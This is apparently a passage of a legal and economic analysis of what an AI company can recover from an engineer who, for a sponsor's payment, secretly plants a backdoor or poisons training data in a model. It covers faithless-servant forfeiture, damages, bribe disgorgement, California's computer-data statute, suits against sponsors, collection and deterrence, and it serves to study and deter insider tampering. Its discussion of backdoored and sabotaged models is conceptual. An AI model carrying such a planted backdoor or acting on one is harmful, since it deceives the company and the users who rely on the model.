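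The next problem is when to value the shares. Phansalkar had never received the fuel-company shares, so the firm kept them, whatever they were worth by then, and returned his $60,000. He had sold another batch, and the court thought the right measure for those was his profit on the sale, about $40,000. This suggests that an engineer would return unsold shares as shares, and that sold shares would be valued at their sale price.

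The engineer's shares were worth $1.75 million in total when they vested. If the engineer sold each batch as it vested, the company can claim that amount. If the engineer kept them all and the price has doubled, the company gets back shares worth $3.5 million. If the price has halved, it gets back shares worth $875,000 and will want their value at vesting instead, but *Phansalkar* gives little support for that.

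A third problem is that companies often grant stock years before it vests. If the grant came before the tampering, the engineer's lawyer will argue that the company awarded the stock while the engineer was still loyal. The wording of *Phansalkar* gives this argument some support, because the court referred in one place to compensation "received" after the first disloyal act and in another to compensation "awarded" after it. The employer has the better argument, because an engineer whose stock vests monthly earns each portion by working that month.

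By the same logic, shares that vested before the first disloyal act are safe from forfeiture. Xuechen Li received $7 million for his xAI shares in a sale that, according to Keegan in *Musk's xAI sues former employee, alleging theft of trade secrets*, came before the alleged copying, so the doctrine would not reach that money even in New York.

### The sum for the invented engineer

The engineer earned $150,000 a month in salary and vested stock, or $2.1 million over the 14 months. The table shows how that figure changes with the facts a company can prove and the approach a judge takes. Stock is valued at vesting unless otherwise noted.

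| Assumption | What the engineer forfeits | Sum |
|---|---|---|
| New York rule, from the tampering to its discovery | 14 months of pay | $2.1 million |
| New York rule, but the engineer struck the deal with the sponsor two months before the tampering | 16 months of pay | $2.4 million |
| The company can prove disloyalty only for the last three months | 3 months of pay | $450,000 |
| A New Jersey judge counts only the two months in which the engineer worked on the change | 2 months of pay | $300,000 |
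| A judge following the Restatement finds that the change tainted a quarter of the engineer's work | 25 percent of 14 months' pay | $525,000 |
| The court doesn't treat vested stock as pay | 14 months of salary only | $350,000 |
| New York rule, and the engineer kept the shares, which have doubled in price | Salary, plus the shares | $3.85 million |

The second row follows from *Phansalkar*, where the employee's disloyalty began when he kept quiet about a benefit, before he did anything else. An engineer who has agreed to take money for altering the model is already disloyal, even before altering it. Bank or message records showing when the sponsor first made contact could therefore be worth $150,000 for each month earlier they place the start of the disloyalty.

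The third row is the more likely problem, since a company may have logs of what the engineer did recently but none from the time of the original change. Saved versions of the model can help date the change, but they don't show who made it.

The company can't recover the same shares under both a clawback clause and the doctrine. If New York law applies, it would usually prefer the doctrine, because the model clause set out earlier returns only the after-tax value of the stock, while Scheindlin deducted only the criminal restitution from the pay Skowron had to return. The engineer would thus owe the full $1.75 million. The engineer might recover some of the tax on a later return, though a finding of deliberate wrongdoing would make that harder.

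The award would be $2.1 million, less than 4 percent of the retraining bill. But the engineer has $4 million in savings, so the company has a realistic chance of collecting it.

### Is it fair to take all of it?

Sullivan's 2011 article in the *Wisconsin Law Review*, *Mastering the Faithless Servant?*, is the best-known criticism of the doctrine. It argues that the doctrine fits badly with the rest of employment and contract law. The employer keeps the work and also recovers the wages, regardless of what it lost. If a contract required any disloyal employee to repay every dollar earned since the first breach, a judge might well strike down the clause as a penalty, but New York judges impose the same result without one.

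The usual reply is that the doctrine is meant to deter disloyalty, not to compensate anyone. In *Whalen*, the Appellate Division, Third Department quoted an earlier Court of Appeals decision saying that such a claim is meant to prevent disloyalty by removing any inducement to it. If disloyal employees owed only the proven loss, they would be no worse off than before whenever that loss was small or hard to prove. The court also worried that judges would otherwise have to decide how much of a salary went to honest work, which they have no good way of measuring. That worry has some force for a training engineer, who may have spent the same week improving a model and corrupting it.

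The reply supports taking more than the loss, but it does much less to justify the particular amount, which depends on the employee's pay and how long the secret lasted, not on the harm. A junior engineer on $15,000 a month who ruins a $60 million model and is caught after two months forfeits $30,000. A senior colleague who slows down a minor research project and hides it for three years could forfeit $5.4 million. Under New Jersey's factors, a judge can reduce the senior colleague's forfeiture after weighing how far the conduct endangered the business. The judge can't increase the junior engineer's, because no version of the doctrine takes more than the employee was paid.

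## Claiming damages and the sponsor's money

Forfeiture can't exceed the engineer's pay, but damages can. In principle, a company that spends $60 million replacing a subverted model can claim the full amount from the engineer who altered it. But it has to prove the loss, show that the engineer caused it, and find someone who can pay. The sponsor's $3 million is easier to claim because the company doesn't have to prove any loss.

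### Proving the loss

A company may be able to recover losses in tort that it couldn't recover in contract. Contract damages are limited to foreseeable losses, a rule that goes back to the English case *Hadley v Baxendale* (1854), but this limit doesn't apply to torts. Section 3333 of California's Civil Code covers all the harm that a tort proximately caused, whether or not anyone could have anticipated it. An engineer hired to tune a chatbot might not have foreseen that a hospital would later rely on it, so the company would want to claim the hospital's losses in tort. *Guild* supports such a claim by treating disloyalty as a tort.

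A tort claim fails if the company can't prove a loss, and some courts are strict about what counts as one. DeMott's *Breach of Fiduciary Duty* discusses *News America Marketing v. Marquis*, a Connecticut case about a marketing executive who took emails and store lists with him when he resigned. He had been disloyal, but his employer lost because it couldn't show that he had used the material or harmed the company in any other way. The court also refused to count the cost of investigating him because it regarded the investigation as preparation for the lawsuit. An AI company should therefore keep the cost of searching the model for hidden behavior separate from the cost of experts its lawyers hire.

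The engineer's lawyer will dispute the $60 million on three grounds. A company can recover only reasonable repair costs, so if the engineer altered only the post-training data, the lawyer will say that repeating that stage would have been enough. The company may also have used its own chips. If they would otherwise have sat idle, the real cost was mostly electricity, but if the company had to postpone another training run or turn away paying customers, it lost much more. Finally, the company releases a new model about every five months and was going to replace this one anyway, so the lawyer will say the engineer owes only the extra cost of replacing it early. The company can best answer all three points with a record, made at the time, of why it chose to retrain and what it gave up to do so.

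Causation is fairly simple to prove after a subversion, because the company wouldn't have retrained a working model without the backdoor, but much harder after a sabotage. Suppose a model scores eight points lower than expected on a coding test, and the team changed its training settings in the same month that the engineer corrupted some data. Under California law, the engineer's act must have been a substantial factor in the harm, which normally means that the harm would not have happened without it. The company can train small models with and without the corrupted files, and with the old and new settings. If the files account for two of the eight points, it has a claim for part of the loss, though small models may not behave like large ones. ByteDance's team would have struggled to run such a test afterwards, since it couldn't tell bad hardware from bad code while the faults were happening.

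Lost sales are harder still to prove, because the company must show them with reasonable certainty. In *Sargon Enterprises v. University of Southern California* (2012), a small maker of dental implants said it had lost the chance to become a world leader because of a botched clinical trial. Its expert put the lost profits at up to about $1 billion. The California Supreme Court upheld the trial judge's decision to exclude this testimony as speculative. An AI company that claims a share of a market it might have won would face the same objection. Refunds it has paid to customers are much better evidence.

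### Punitive damages

Punitive damages are added to compensation to punish the wrongdoer. In California, the employer must prove malice, oppression or fraud by clear and convincing evidence. Secretly planting a backdoor for money would probably qualify, but the award may be smaller than the employer hopes.

WhatsApp sued NSO Group, an Israeli company whose spyware had used WhatsApp to get into people's phones. In 2025 a California jury awarded WhatsApp $444,719 in compensation and $167,254,000 in punitive damages. According to Davis Polk, WhatsApp's law firm, the jury found that NSO acted with malice, oppression or fraud when it violated section 502 of the Penal Code, the computer statute an employer would also use against a saboteur.

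The punitive award was more than 376 times the compensation. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California (2025) reviewed it under constitutional due process, which requires a judge to consider how reprehensible the conduct was, how the award compares with the harm, and what civil penalties apply in similar cases. The judge cut the award to nine times the compensation, about $4 million. She reasoned that courts had seen too few cases of unlawful surveillance in the smartphone era to call NSO's conduct "particularly egregious", as quoted in Scroll's *US court bans NSO Group from using spyware to target WhatsApp users*. An engineer's lawyer could make the same argument about model tampering, which courts have seen even less often.

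An individual's finances also limit punitive damages. Under *Adams v. Murakami* (1991), a plaintiff in California must prove the defendant's financial condition, and appeals courts often strike down punitive awards much above 10 percent of the defendant's net worth. An engineer who has $7 million and already owes $60 million has no net worth. Punitive damages are more useful against a rich sponsor, or when the company catches the change early and its own loss is small. If the company spent $200,000 on repairs, punitive damages of nine times that amount would add $1.8 million.

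### The sponsor's payment

Section 8.02 of the Agency Restatement, reproduced in the American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts* (2006), bars agents from taking a "material benefit" from outsiders. That covers more than cash, and should include shares, cryptocurrency or a promised job. An agent who takes such a benefit owes it to the principal.

New York's leading case is *Western Electric Co. v. Brenner* (Cooke, 1977). Western Electric alleged that Francis Brenner, who negotiated its property deals, demanded $50,000 from a construction company in 1971 for helping it win a building contract, and received the money. It sued in May 1975. Brenner argued that the claim was a tort, with a three-year time limit. Judge Cooke held for a unanimous Court of Appeals that it was essentially a contract claim, with a six-year limit, because Brenner would have owed no duty without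 the job. He added that an employee must hand over a profit made on the employer's business even if taking it wasn't disloyal, unless the two have agreed otherwise. Under the six-year limit, a company that finds a four-year-old backdoor could still have time to sue the engineer.

The California Court of Appeal reached a similar result for fiduciaries in *Center for Healthcare Education and Research v. International Congress for Joint Reconstruction* (2020). Mark Sacaris ran medical conferences for a group of surgeons, who gave him control of their accounts. He supplied the staff through his own company, marked up their hourly rates by up to 80 percent, and approved the invoices without showing them to the board. The undisclosed markups earned $1,430,260 in profit over about four years. The trial judge awarded the surgeons none of it because they hadn't shown that they paid more than the market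 rate. The appeals court reversed, holding that a principal who seeks disgorgement needs to prove only a reasonable approximation of the gain. The fiduciary then has to prove any deductions, and bears the risk if the figures are uncertain.

The court sent the case back for the trial judge to choose a fair amount instead of awarding the $1,430,260 itself, but warned that awarding nothing would not deter such conduct. Sacaris had provided real services for his money, which the judge could weigh in choosing the amount. An engineer who took $3 million to install a backdoor would have provided nothing the company wanted, and would have little basis for asking to keep any of the money.

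Sacaris was a fiduciary, though, and a junior engineer may not be. In that case the company can rely on section 2860 of the Labor Code, which isn't limited to fiduciaries.

A court can go further and impose a constructive trust, which treats the engineer as holding particular property on the company's behalf. The best-known example against an employee is the U.S. Supreme Court's decision in *Snepp v. United States* (1980). Frank Snepp, a former CIA officer, published a book about the agency's work in Vietnam without submitting it for the review he had agreed to in writing. The government conceded, for the purposes of the case, that the book contained no classified information. The Court still awarded the government all his profits from the book, which had already earned him about $60,000.

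The Supreme Court's reasons in Snepp v. United States apply well to a subverted model. It was almost impossible to put a dollar figure on the harm, and the Court thought nominal damages were "certain to deter no one". A trial over punitive damages would have forced the CIA to disclose secrets to prove its case. An AI company claiming $60 million in damages has a similar problem, because the engineer's lawyers can demand the training records behind the figure. To claim the sponsor's money, the company mainly needs bank records and evidence of why the sponsor paid.

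Three justices dissented, calling the remedy "unprecedented and drastic". The majority relied heavily on an agreement in which Snepp acknowledged a position of trust. A private employer can't count on a court treating its engineers like intelligence officers. But *Brenner* and the older New York cases support a constructive trust over a bribe even without such an agreement.

The trust extends to anything the engineer buys with the sponsor's money. If the engineer put the sponsor's $3 million into shares that are now worth $5 million, the company can claim the shares. If the engineer instead mixed it with other money in an account whose balance later fell to $500,000, the trust normally covers no more than $500,000, even if the engineer later added more money. The company can still claim the rest of the $3 million as an ordinary debt.

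The company can often recover both the bribe and its losses. DeMott's example is *Tarnowski v. Resop* (1952), in which a Minnesota buyer's agent took a secret commission from the sellers and recommended a bad business after a superficial inspection. The agent had to hand over the commission and pay the buyer's losses, including the legal costs of suing the sellers. English law also entitles the principal to the bribe, and the UK Supreme Court confirmed in 2014 that the agent holds it on trust. But since *Mahesan v Malaysia Government Officers' Co-operative Housing Society* (1978), an English claimant must choose between the bribe and damages for the loss. If the loss is $60 million and the bribe is $3 million, the better choice depends on how much the engineer can pay.

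### A statute about altering data

Section 502 of California's Penal Code fits tampering better than trade-secret law does. Its stated aims include protecting the "integrity" of computers and data. It defines data to include representations of information or knowledge in any form, which seems broad enough to cover model weights and training examples. Under section 502(c)(4), the company need only show that the engineer knowingly accessed data and changed it without permission, as someone does when poisoning a training set. It doesn't have to show that the engineer misused a secret.

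Another part of the section covers disrupting computer services or denying them to an authorized user, which fits killing a colleague's training runs. Terry Childs, the San Francisco engineer who withheld the city's passwords, argued that this part couldn't apply to him because he was an employee with authorized access. The Court of Appeal held that it can apply to an employee who uses authorized access to disrupt service to another lawful user (Shaw Law Group, 2013). An engineer will still cite decisions that read the statute more narrowly. Nossaman's *Strategies for Businesses Protecting Electronic Data within California* noted that California's courts had disagreed about whether the statute requires unauthorized access or whether misusing data is enough.

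The measure of damages is better for the employer than in *Marquis*. *CA Penal Code § 502* (California Legislature, 2024) requires compensation to include what the owner reasonably and necessarily spent to verify whether its data was altered. That should cover the $3 million search used earlier to justify the contract's fixed sum, a cost that a Connecticut court might have refused to award. No court is known to have decided whether "damage or loss" under the section includes retraining a model.

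Until 2026 the company also risked losing this claim if the engineer had used confidential information, because some federal judges thought that California's trade-secret statute displaced it, and no published state opinion had settled the point. The court in *Guild* (opinion available on FindLaw) rejected displacement. It reasoned that the two laws address different problems, one concerning intellectual property and the other electronic data and how people store and manipulate it. It also reasoned that the legislature could hardly have meant one law to displace the other, because it created the first civil claim for computer crimes in the same month of 1984 in which it passed the trade-secret statute, and widened that claim in 2000. Guild's interference claims survived too, because the court saw the case mainly as one about a scheme to sabotage a branch, not the taking of information.

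### Suing the sponsor

A claim against a wealthy sponsor may be worth more to the company than everything the engineer owns. To hold someone liable in California for aiding a breach of loyalty, the company must prove that they actually knew of the breach and gave substantial assistance or encouragement. A sponsor who pays an engineer to plant a backdoor meets both requirements. xAI lacked evidence of payment and knowledge in its case against OpenAI. A liable sponsor owes the whole economic loss jointly with the engineer, so the company can collect all $60 million from whichever of them has it.

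When the person who paid the engineer works for another company, the next step is to show that this company is liable too. Under section 7.07 of the Agency Restatement, an employer is liable for a tort that its employee commits while working for it, but not for an independent course of conduct that the employee didn't intend to serve any purpose of the employer. If a research director at a rival lab pays the engineer from the lab's budget to slow a competitor down, the lab is probably liable. It probably isn't liable if the director uses his own money because he has bet on the competitor's shares falling.

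The company can also claim from the briber without proving a loss. In *Donemar, Inc. v. Molloy* (Pound, 1930), a supplier had allegedly paid $4,555.05 to a customer's employee who helped settle the supplier's disputed bill for $57,500. The jury found for the customer but awarded it six cents, having heard that nothing more was due if the goods were worth the price. New York's highest court ordered a new trial, holding that neither the briber nor the employee may keep the amount of the bribe. But that reasoning assumes that the briber added the bribe to the price, and a backdoor's sponsor usually isn't selling the company anything. *Williams Electronics Games v. Garrity* (2004), in which a federal appeals court let an employer seek the profits that suppliers had made by bribing its buyer, may be a better precedent.

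A sponsor may have promised to cover whatever the engineer has to pay. Guild alleged that CrossCountry agreed to indemnify the employees it recruited, and that nobody honored the agreement after the arbitrator ruled. The trial judge rejected that claim, and Guild apparently dropped it on appeal. Such a promise to a saboteur would probably be void in California, where people cannot enforce an indemnity for a future act they knew was unlawful. The promise would still be strong evidence of what the sponsor knew.

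### When the sponsor is a foreign government

The Foreign Sovereign Immunities Act of 1976 bars most suits against foreign states in American courts. One exception covers torts that damage property in the United States, but most courts apply it only if the entire tort happened there. In *Doe v. Ethiopia* (2017), a man in Maryland alleged that Ethiopia had infected his computer with spyware. A federal appeals court dismissed his case because the plan and the infected file had come from abroad. An AI company would have a better argument, since its engineer altered the model in California. It could cite *Liu v. Republic of China* (1989), in which the federal appeals court that covers California let a widow sue Taiwan over a murder in the state that Taiwan's intelligence chief had ordered. But the exception doesn't cover claims for deceit or interference with contract. It also doesn't cover policy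 choices, and governments can argue that espionage is one.

Winning a judgment against a foreign state might not help the company much, because the state's property in the United States is mostly immune from seizure unless the state uses it for business, and the state itself is generally not liable for punitive damages. The company would also have to prove who ultimately supplied the money, which an intelligence service would have tried to hide.

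A private go-between is a more promising defendant. According to JURIST's *US jury orders NSO Group to pay WhatsApp $168M in damages*, NSO argued that government agencies, not the company, operated its software "within the scope of their sovereign authority". But an appeals court had refused in 2021 to give NSO a state's immunity. Being abroad didn't protect it either. EPIC's *When Courts Reach the Merits, Spyware Loses* points out that the hacking exploited servers in California and that WhatsApp was able to question NSO's witnesses. Section 502 also treats a person who causes access to a computer from another jurisdiction as having accessed it in both places. Yet when the judge barred the company from targeting WhatsApp, she excluded NSO's government customers from the order because they were not parties to the case.

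A go-between with no American assets could ignore a judgment. The United States has no general treaty requiring other countries to enforce its court judgments, and a court in the sponsor's own country is unlikely to help.

### What Guild's arbitrator awarded

Guild's arbitration is one of the few cases with figures for what disloyal employees at different levels owe for the same scheme. In 2023 the arbitrator ordered the branch manager, Christopher Flowers, to pay $10,605,359 for lost profits, exemplary (punitive) damages, restitution, and legal fees and costs. The senior loan officer, Cory Flynn, owed $113,478 in restitution, and the operations manager, Lisa Joliffe, owed $17,642.

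The manager's share was almost 99 percent of the total. The court's opinion doesn't explain the division, but it fits the allegations that Flowers ran the branch and recruited his subordinates for the rival. A junior engineer who carried out a senior colleague's plan might hope for a similarly small share of the liability, but an engineer who altered the model alone couldn't.

The amount Guild has collected is not public. National Mortgage News' *Guild Mortgage poaching suit against CrossCountry is revived* reported that it was unknown whether the three had settled and that their lawyer had declined to comment.

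### Collecting from the engineer

To collect on a judgment, the company has to find the engineer's property and have officers seize it, and the law protects some of that property from seizure.

The engineer's retirement savings are the hardest assets for creditors to reach. In *Guidry v. Sheet Metal Workers* (1990), the Supreme Court refused to let a union take the pension of an official who had embezzled from it, because federal law protects pension benefits from creditors. The same law covers most workplace 401(k) accounts. California homeowners can also protect some of their home equity, up to a little over $700,000 in expensive counties such as San Francisco. The limit is much lower in New York City, and Florida and Texas have no dollar limit. A court may still reach a house that the engineer bought with the sponsor's money.

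Suppose the hypothetical engineer's $4 million in savings includes $600,000 in a 401(k) and $700,000 in protected home equity. The legal costs below are rough guesses.

| | If the company traces the sponsor's $3 million | If that money has gone |
|---|---|---|
| Savings | $4.0 million | $4.0 million |
| Sponsor's payment | $3.0 million | $0 |
| Protected 401(k) and home value | −$1.3 million | −$1.3 million |
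| Engineer's spending on lawyers | −$1.0 million | −$1.0 million |
| What the company can collect | $4.7 million | $1.7 million |
| Company's own legal costs | −$1.5 million | −$1.5 million |
| Net recovery | $3.2 million | $0.2 million |

Even the better result covers about 5 percent of the $60 million retraining bill. The $2.1 million award of forfeited pay doesn't increase that amount, since it would come out of the same savings.

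The engineer's future earnings won't cover the shortfall. If the engineer finds a job that pays $140,000 a year after tax, a creditor in California can normally take up to 20 percent of that, or $28,000. Unpaid judgments there generally carry 10 percent interest, which on $60 million is $6 million a year.

The engineer may also file for bankruptcy, which cancels many debts. In a Chapter 7 case, in which a trustee sells the debtor's unprotected property, a debt for "willful and malicious injury" is not cancelled. Under *Kawaauhau v. Geiger* (1998), the debtor must have intended the injury, not merely the act that led to it. An engineer who wrecked a model out of spite would therefore still owe the debt, while one who planted a trigger as a private experiment, expecting no harm, might not. The company should ask the judge or arbitrator who hears its claim for an express finding that the engineer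 meant to injure it. It must also object in the bankruptcy court by a deadline, usually 60 days after the first date set for the creditors' meeting, or the debt may be cancelled anyway.

Chapter 13, under which people with regular income repay what they can over three to five years, is more lenient to saboteurs. It can wipe out a debt for willful damage to property, though not one for fraud or for willfully injuring a person. Only people with limited debts qualify, and the ceiling for fixed unsecured debts is a little over $500,000. Someone who already owes $60 million under a judgment therefore can't use it, but a junior engineer who owes $200,000 for wasted computing could.

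The engineer's own insurance is unlikely to pay. Section 533 of California's Insurance Code bars insurers from covering an insured person's willful acts, and home insurance policies usually exclude deliberate harm and work done for an employer.

The employer's insurance is more promising. A decision published by the New York State Courts describes how an insurer reimbursed the utility Con Edison for certain losses from employee dishonesty under a commercial crime policy. In return, Con Edison assigned its claims to the insurer, which pursued the defendants itself. But many crime policies cover the theft of money or property, and an insurer could argue that an engineer who altered a model took nothing. An AI company should ask for wording that covers malicious changes to models and data by its own staff, and check whether the policy limit is close to the cost of retraining.

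## Judging whether the threat of a civil suit deters an engineer

The company in the invented example lost $60 million and can expect to recover about $3 million at best. The threat of a suit might still deter an engineer, because deterrence depends on what the engineer stands to lose rather than what the company collects. The prospect of spending $1 million on lawyers may discourage the engineer, even though none of that money goes to the company.

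### The chance of getting caught

The economist Gary Becker argued in *Crime and Punishment* (1968) that people commit an offense when they expect more from it than from any other use of their time and money. He thought offenders had the same basic motives as other people but different costs and benefits. He meant this theory to cover tax evasion and white-collar crime as well as robbery, and it applies just as easily to a civil wrong.

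Let G be the engineer's gain if the company never finds out, L the engineer's net loss if the company finds out and wins, and p the chance that it does. An engineer who cares only about money will tamper when

(1 − p) × G > p × L

or, rearranged, when p is below G / (G + L).

The hypothetical engineer gains $3 million from the sponsor. If the company wins and takes back that payment and 14 months of pay, the engineer ends up $2.1 million worse off than an honest colleague. Tampering is therefore profitable on average unless the chance of losing exceeds 3 / (3 + 2.1), or 59 percent. The table shows how this break-even chance falls as the engineer's loss grows.

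| What the engineer loses if the company wins | Net loss | Break-even chance |
|---|---|---|
| The sponsor's payment | $0 | 100% |
| The payment and 14 months of pay | $2.1 million | 59% |
| The payment and all savings, because of a large damages award | $4 million | 43% |
| The payment, all savings and the unvested stock | $7 million | 30% |

The last two rows are slightly too favorable to the company because they include about $1.3 million of the engineer's retirement savings and home equity, which creditors can't reach. Excluding those assets raises the figures to 53 and 34 percent.

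A $60 million judgment deters this engineer no more than a $7 million one, because the engineer has only $7 million to lose, made up of $4 million in savings and $3 million from the sponsor. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) is the classic account of this limit. In its example, someone with $30,000 treats a liability of $100,000 as if it were $30,000. The paper is about accidents, and it shows that the less people own, the less care they take to avoid causing harm. Junior engineers are hard to deter for the same reason. One who has $100,000 in savings and $200,000 in unvested stock, and takes a $500,000 bribe, comes out ahead on average unless the chance of losing the suit exceeds 63 percent.

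Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan's *Upgrading the Theory of Tort Law Failures* distinguishes wrongdoers who can't pay from those who aren't caught, two problems that earlier writers had tended to treat as one. In theory, a company that catches one saboteur in four can make up for the three it misses by taking four times the gain from the one it catches. Here that would be $12 million, but the engineer has only $10 million, including the stock and the bribe.

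It is also easy to overestimate p, because the company has to notice the change, trace it to one person, and then win or get a good settlement. If those chances are 60, 70 and 80 percent (guesses, but not low ones for a backdoor), p is about 34 percent. That is enough to deter only the engineer in the last row of the table.

### Unvested stock as a bond

Becker and George Stigler's *Law Enforcement, Malfeasance, and Compensation of Enforcers* (1974) considers the similar problem of how to stop police and inspectors from taking bribes. It proposes paying these officials more than they could earn elsewhere and withholding part of the money until retirement, so that they would lose more by being dismissed than they could expect to gain from a bribe. The withheld money works like a bond that is returned to an honest official. The extra pay has to be larger when bribes are large or detection is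 unlikely.

Unvested stock can serve as the bond at an AI company, and the company can withhold it the day it dismisses the engineer. But the bond has to be very large if the company rarely catches anyone. If p is 20 percent, the engineer must stand to lose $12 million, so $8 million would have to be in unvested stock, more than five years' worth at the current rate. If p is 10 percent, the unvested stock would have to be $23 million, or about 15 years' worth.

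The bond also deters poorly without the threat of a lawsuit. If the company merely dismisses an engineer, the engineer loses $3 million of stock but keeps the sponsor's $3 million, and so is no worse off than if they had refused the bribe. A company that quietly dismisses saboteurs to avoid publicity therefore gives up most of the deterrent. An engineer who can quickly find another job with a similar grant also loses less than the bond's face value.

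A lab could go further and give write access to its main model only to people who hold a minimum amount of unvested stock. This resembles rules that require a business to own a minimum amount of assets before it may do something dangerous. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, found that such rules can improve people's decisions about risk but may also shut out some who own little. At a lab, such a rule would shut out new graduates and visiting researchers, most of whom are no threat.

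### Prison, career, conscience and impatience

The break-even figures above cover only money that changes hands in or around a civil case. If an engineer with a public record of tampering would earn $1 million a year less for ten years, adding that $10 million to the last row of the table cuts the break-even chance from 30 to 15 percent. Terry Childs was sentenced to four years in prison for withholding San Francisco's passwords. If the engineer faces the same sentence instead of lost earnings, and would pay $2 million to avoid each year of it, the break-even chance is 17 percent. With both the lost earnings and the prison term, it is 11 percent.

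The total loss in that last case is $25 million, and a civil judgment accounts for only the $4 million in savings. Returning the bribe also matters, but a criminal court can usually order that too. So even if the law as a whole deters this engineer, civil liability contributes fairly little. The lawsuit may also deter indirectly by making the dismissal public, since other employers might otherwise never hear of it.

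Conscience is harder to value in money. Most engineers would refuse the sponsor however small the chance of being caught, so the calculation applies only to the few who would consider the offer. Guilt makes those few less likely to accept, and resentment of their employer makes them more likely to.

Impatience weakens civil remedies in particular because they are slow. If the engineer discounts the future by 20 percent a year and a judgment takes three years, the break-even chance rises from 43 to 74 percent when the penalty is losing the payment and all savings. Adding the unvested stock, which the engineer loses immediately, brings it back to 43 percent.

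The calculation also assumes that a dollar lost matters as much as a dollar gained. People who dislike risk will turn down bets that look good on average. The engineer's savings would go from $4 million to either $7 million or the protected $1.3 million. If each doubling of wealth is worth the same to the engineer, the break-even chance is 33 percent instead of 53. The lower threshold helps the employer, although people who sell backdoors are probably less cautious than average. Becker reported that people with judicial experience commonly believe offenders respond more to the probability of punishment than to its size. In his theory, that is true only of people who like taking risks.

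### Certainty and severity

A company can recover only so much from an engineer, but it can keep improving its chance of catching one who secretly alters models. Research on crime also suggests that money is better spent on detection. The criminologist Daniel Nagin's review, *Deterrence in the Twenty-First Century* (2013), found far more consistent evidence that crime is deterred by the certainty of punishment, mainly the chance of getting caught, than by its severity. Chalfin and McCrary's later review, *Criminal Deterrence* (2017), also found stronger evidence for the effect of policing than for that of longer sentences.

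One of the cleaner tests of whether police deter crime comes from Buenos Aires, where the government posted police at Jewish and Muslim institutions after terrorists bombed a Jewish community center in 1994. In *Do Police Reduce Crime?* (2004), Di Tella and Schargrodsky found about 75 percent fewer car thefts on guarded blocks than on others nearby. The effect disappeared within a block or two.

The severity of a penalty does have some effect. California's "three strikes" law threatened people who had two serious convictions with 25 years to life for a third felony. In *Does Three Strikes Deter?* (2007), Helland and Tabarrok compared people with two such convictions to people who had stood trial for two such offenses but been convicted of only one. The threat reduced felony arrests by 17 to 20 percent, a modest effect for such a severe penalty.

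Two other studies examined settings closer to an office. Olken's *Monitoring Corruption* (2007) describes an experiment on about 600 village road projects in Indonesia, where local officials could pocket part of the budget. Raising the chance of a government audit from 4 percent to certainty reduced the share of money that went missing by eight percentage points, but a good deal still went missing even when officials knew that auditors were coming. In *Cleaning House* (2015), Pierce, Snow and McAfee studied 392 restaurants that installed software to flag suspicious transactions by waiters. Identifiable theft fell by roughly a fifth, and revenue rose by about 7 percent.

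The speed of punishment may matter less for deterrence than reformers once hoped. Hawaii's HOPE program gave people on probation a few days in jail, almost immediately, for every violation. In a randomized trial published in 2009, participants were 55 percent less likely than others on probation to be arrested for a new crime. A larger trial at four sites on the US mainland, published in 2016, found no clear benefit. The slowness of civil courts might therefore weaken deterrence less than the discounting calculation implies, although it's hard to generalize from people on probation to well-paid engineers.

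These penalties can't deter people who don't know about them. In *The Missing Link in General Deterrence Research* (2005), Kleck and colleagues surveyed 1,500 residents of large US urban counties and found essentially no relationship between how harshly a county punished crime and how harshly its residents thought it did. Few engineers have heard of the faithless-servant doctrine. An employer who wants the doctrine to deter them has to explain it, and the page on model changes that staff sign each year is a natural place to do so.

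### What known saboteurs were like

The best-known evidence on sabotage by employees is *Insider Threat Study* (Keeney et al., 2005), by the CERT program at Carnegie Mellon and the US Secret Service. It used case records and interviews to examine 49 attacks on the computer systems of American organizations between 1996 and 2002. In 92 percent of the cases, an event at work, such as a dismissal or a dispute, triggered the attack. Revenge was a motive in 84 percent. Most of the attackers had planned the attack in advance, and most had already behaved in ways that worried people at work.

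Fifty-nine percent of the attackers were former employees, and fewer than half still had authorized access when they struck. Many got in through shared accounts or accounts they had secretly created. Employers could have prevented many of these attacks by closing accounts properly, without relying on the law. Most organizations noticed the attack only when a system misbehaved or stopped working.

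These files can't show how well lawsuits deter people, because they cover only those who weren't deterred. They also leave out anyone who was never found, which probably biases them toward angry and careless attackers. A subversion that leaves the product working would be especially likely to escape notice. Martin and Mercer (2025) acknowledge in *I'm Sorry Dave* that personnel security, the practice of managing risks from insiders, relies heavily on customs with little empirical support.

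### What lawsuits do to people who change jobs

The evidence is better on civil law's effect on employees who want to leave for a rival. Michigan banned non-competes until 1985, when its legislature repealed the ban, apparently by accident, as part of an antitrust reform. In *Mobility, Skills, and the Michigan Non-Compete Experiment* (2009), Marx, Strumsky and Fleming used patent records to compare Michigan inventors, before and after the repeal, with inventors in other states that did not enforce non-competes. Job changes in Michigan fell by about 8 percent relative to those states, and by more among narrow specialists.

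A company's reputation for suing matters too. Agarwal, Ganco and Ziedonis, in *Reputations for Toughness in Patent Enforcement* (2009), studied American semiconductor companies and the inventors who left them. When an inventor's old employer had often sued over patents, the new employer built less on the old employer's technology. An AI company would want its lawsuits to have a similar deterrent effect.

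The threat of a suit can deter workers even when a court wouldn't enforce the contract. Starr, Prescott and Bishara surveyed about 11,500 people for *The Behavioral Effects of (Unenforceable) Contracts* (2020). Workers with non-competes often cited them as a reason for turning down a competitor's offer, even in states whose courts won't enforce such agreements. Those who thought a lawsuit was more likely were more likely to give this reason. The survey can't rule out that more cautious people are more likely to accept such contracts.

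These studies show that ordinary skilled employees consider the risk of a civil suit. But taking a job with a competitor is public, so the old employer nearly always finds out. In the calculation, p is close to 100 percent before anyone files a complaint, and the remaining uncertainty is whether the employer will sue and win. Someone who plants a backdoor expects nobody to find out, so the threat of a suit that keeps an engineer from joining a rival may not keep one from secretly working for it.

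### The aggrieved employee

By his own account, Tian Keyu belongs to the largest group in the CERT files. He stopped a colleague's runs to retaliate, and he got that satisfaction immediately. ByteDance could not have taken it away by suing him the next day. Someone acting in retaliation is unlikely to be calculating the odds.

Still, an angry employee may be the easiest to deter, because the gain is small and sabotage tends to get noticed. Suppose that revenge was worth $50,000 to an engineer who risked losing $500,000 in pay and stock. The engineer would expect to lose if the chance of being caught was above about 9 percent, and a few people killing each other's jobs on a shared cluster surely face a higher chance than that, provided that the machines record who did it. The difficulty is getting them to think about the risk before they act. A message that appears when someone stops another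 person's run, giving the name that will be logged, would probably do more than a clause in a contract signed three years earlier. Managers can also act on the warning signs that appear in most of the CERT cases.

### The paid agent

Martin and Mercer think insiders can do the most harm when a capable outside organization recruits and directs them. The calculation also describes these insiders best, because they act for money and have time to think.

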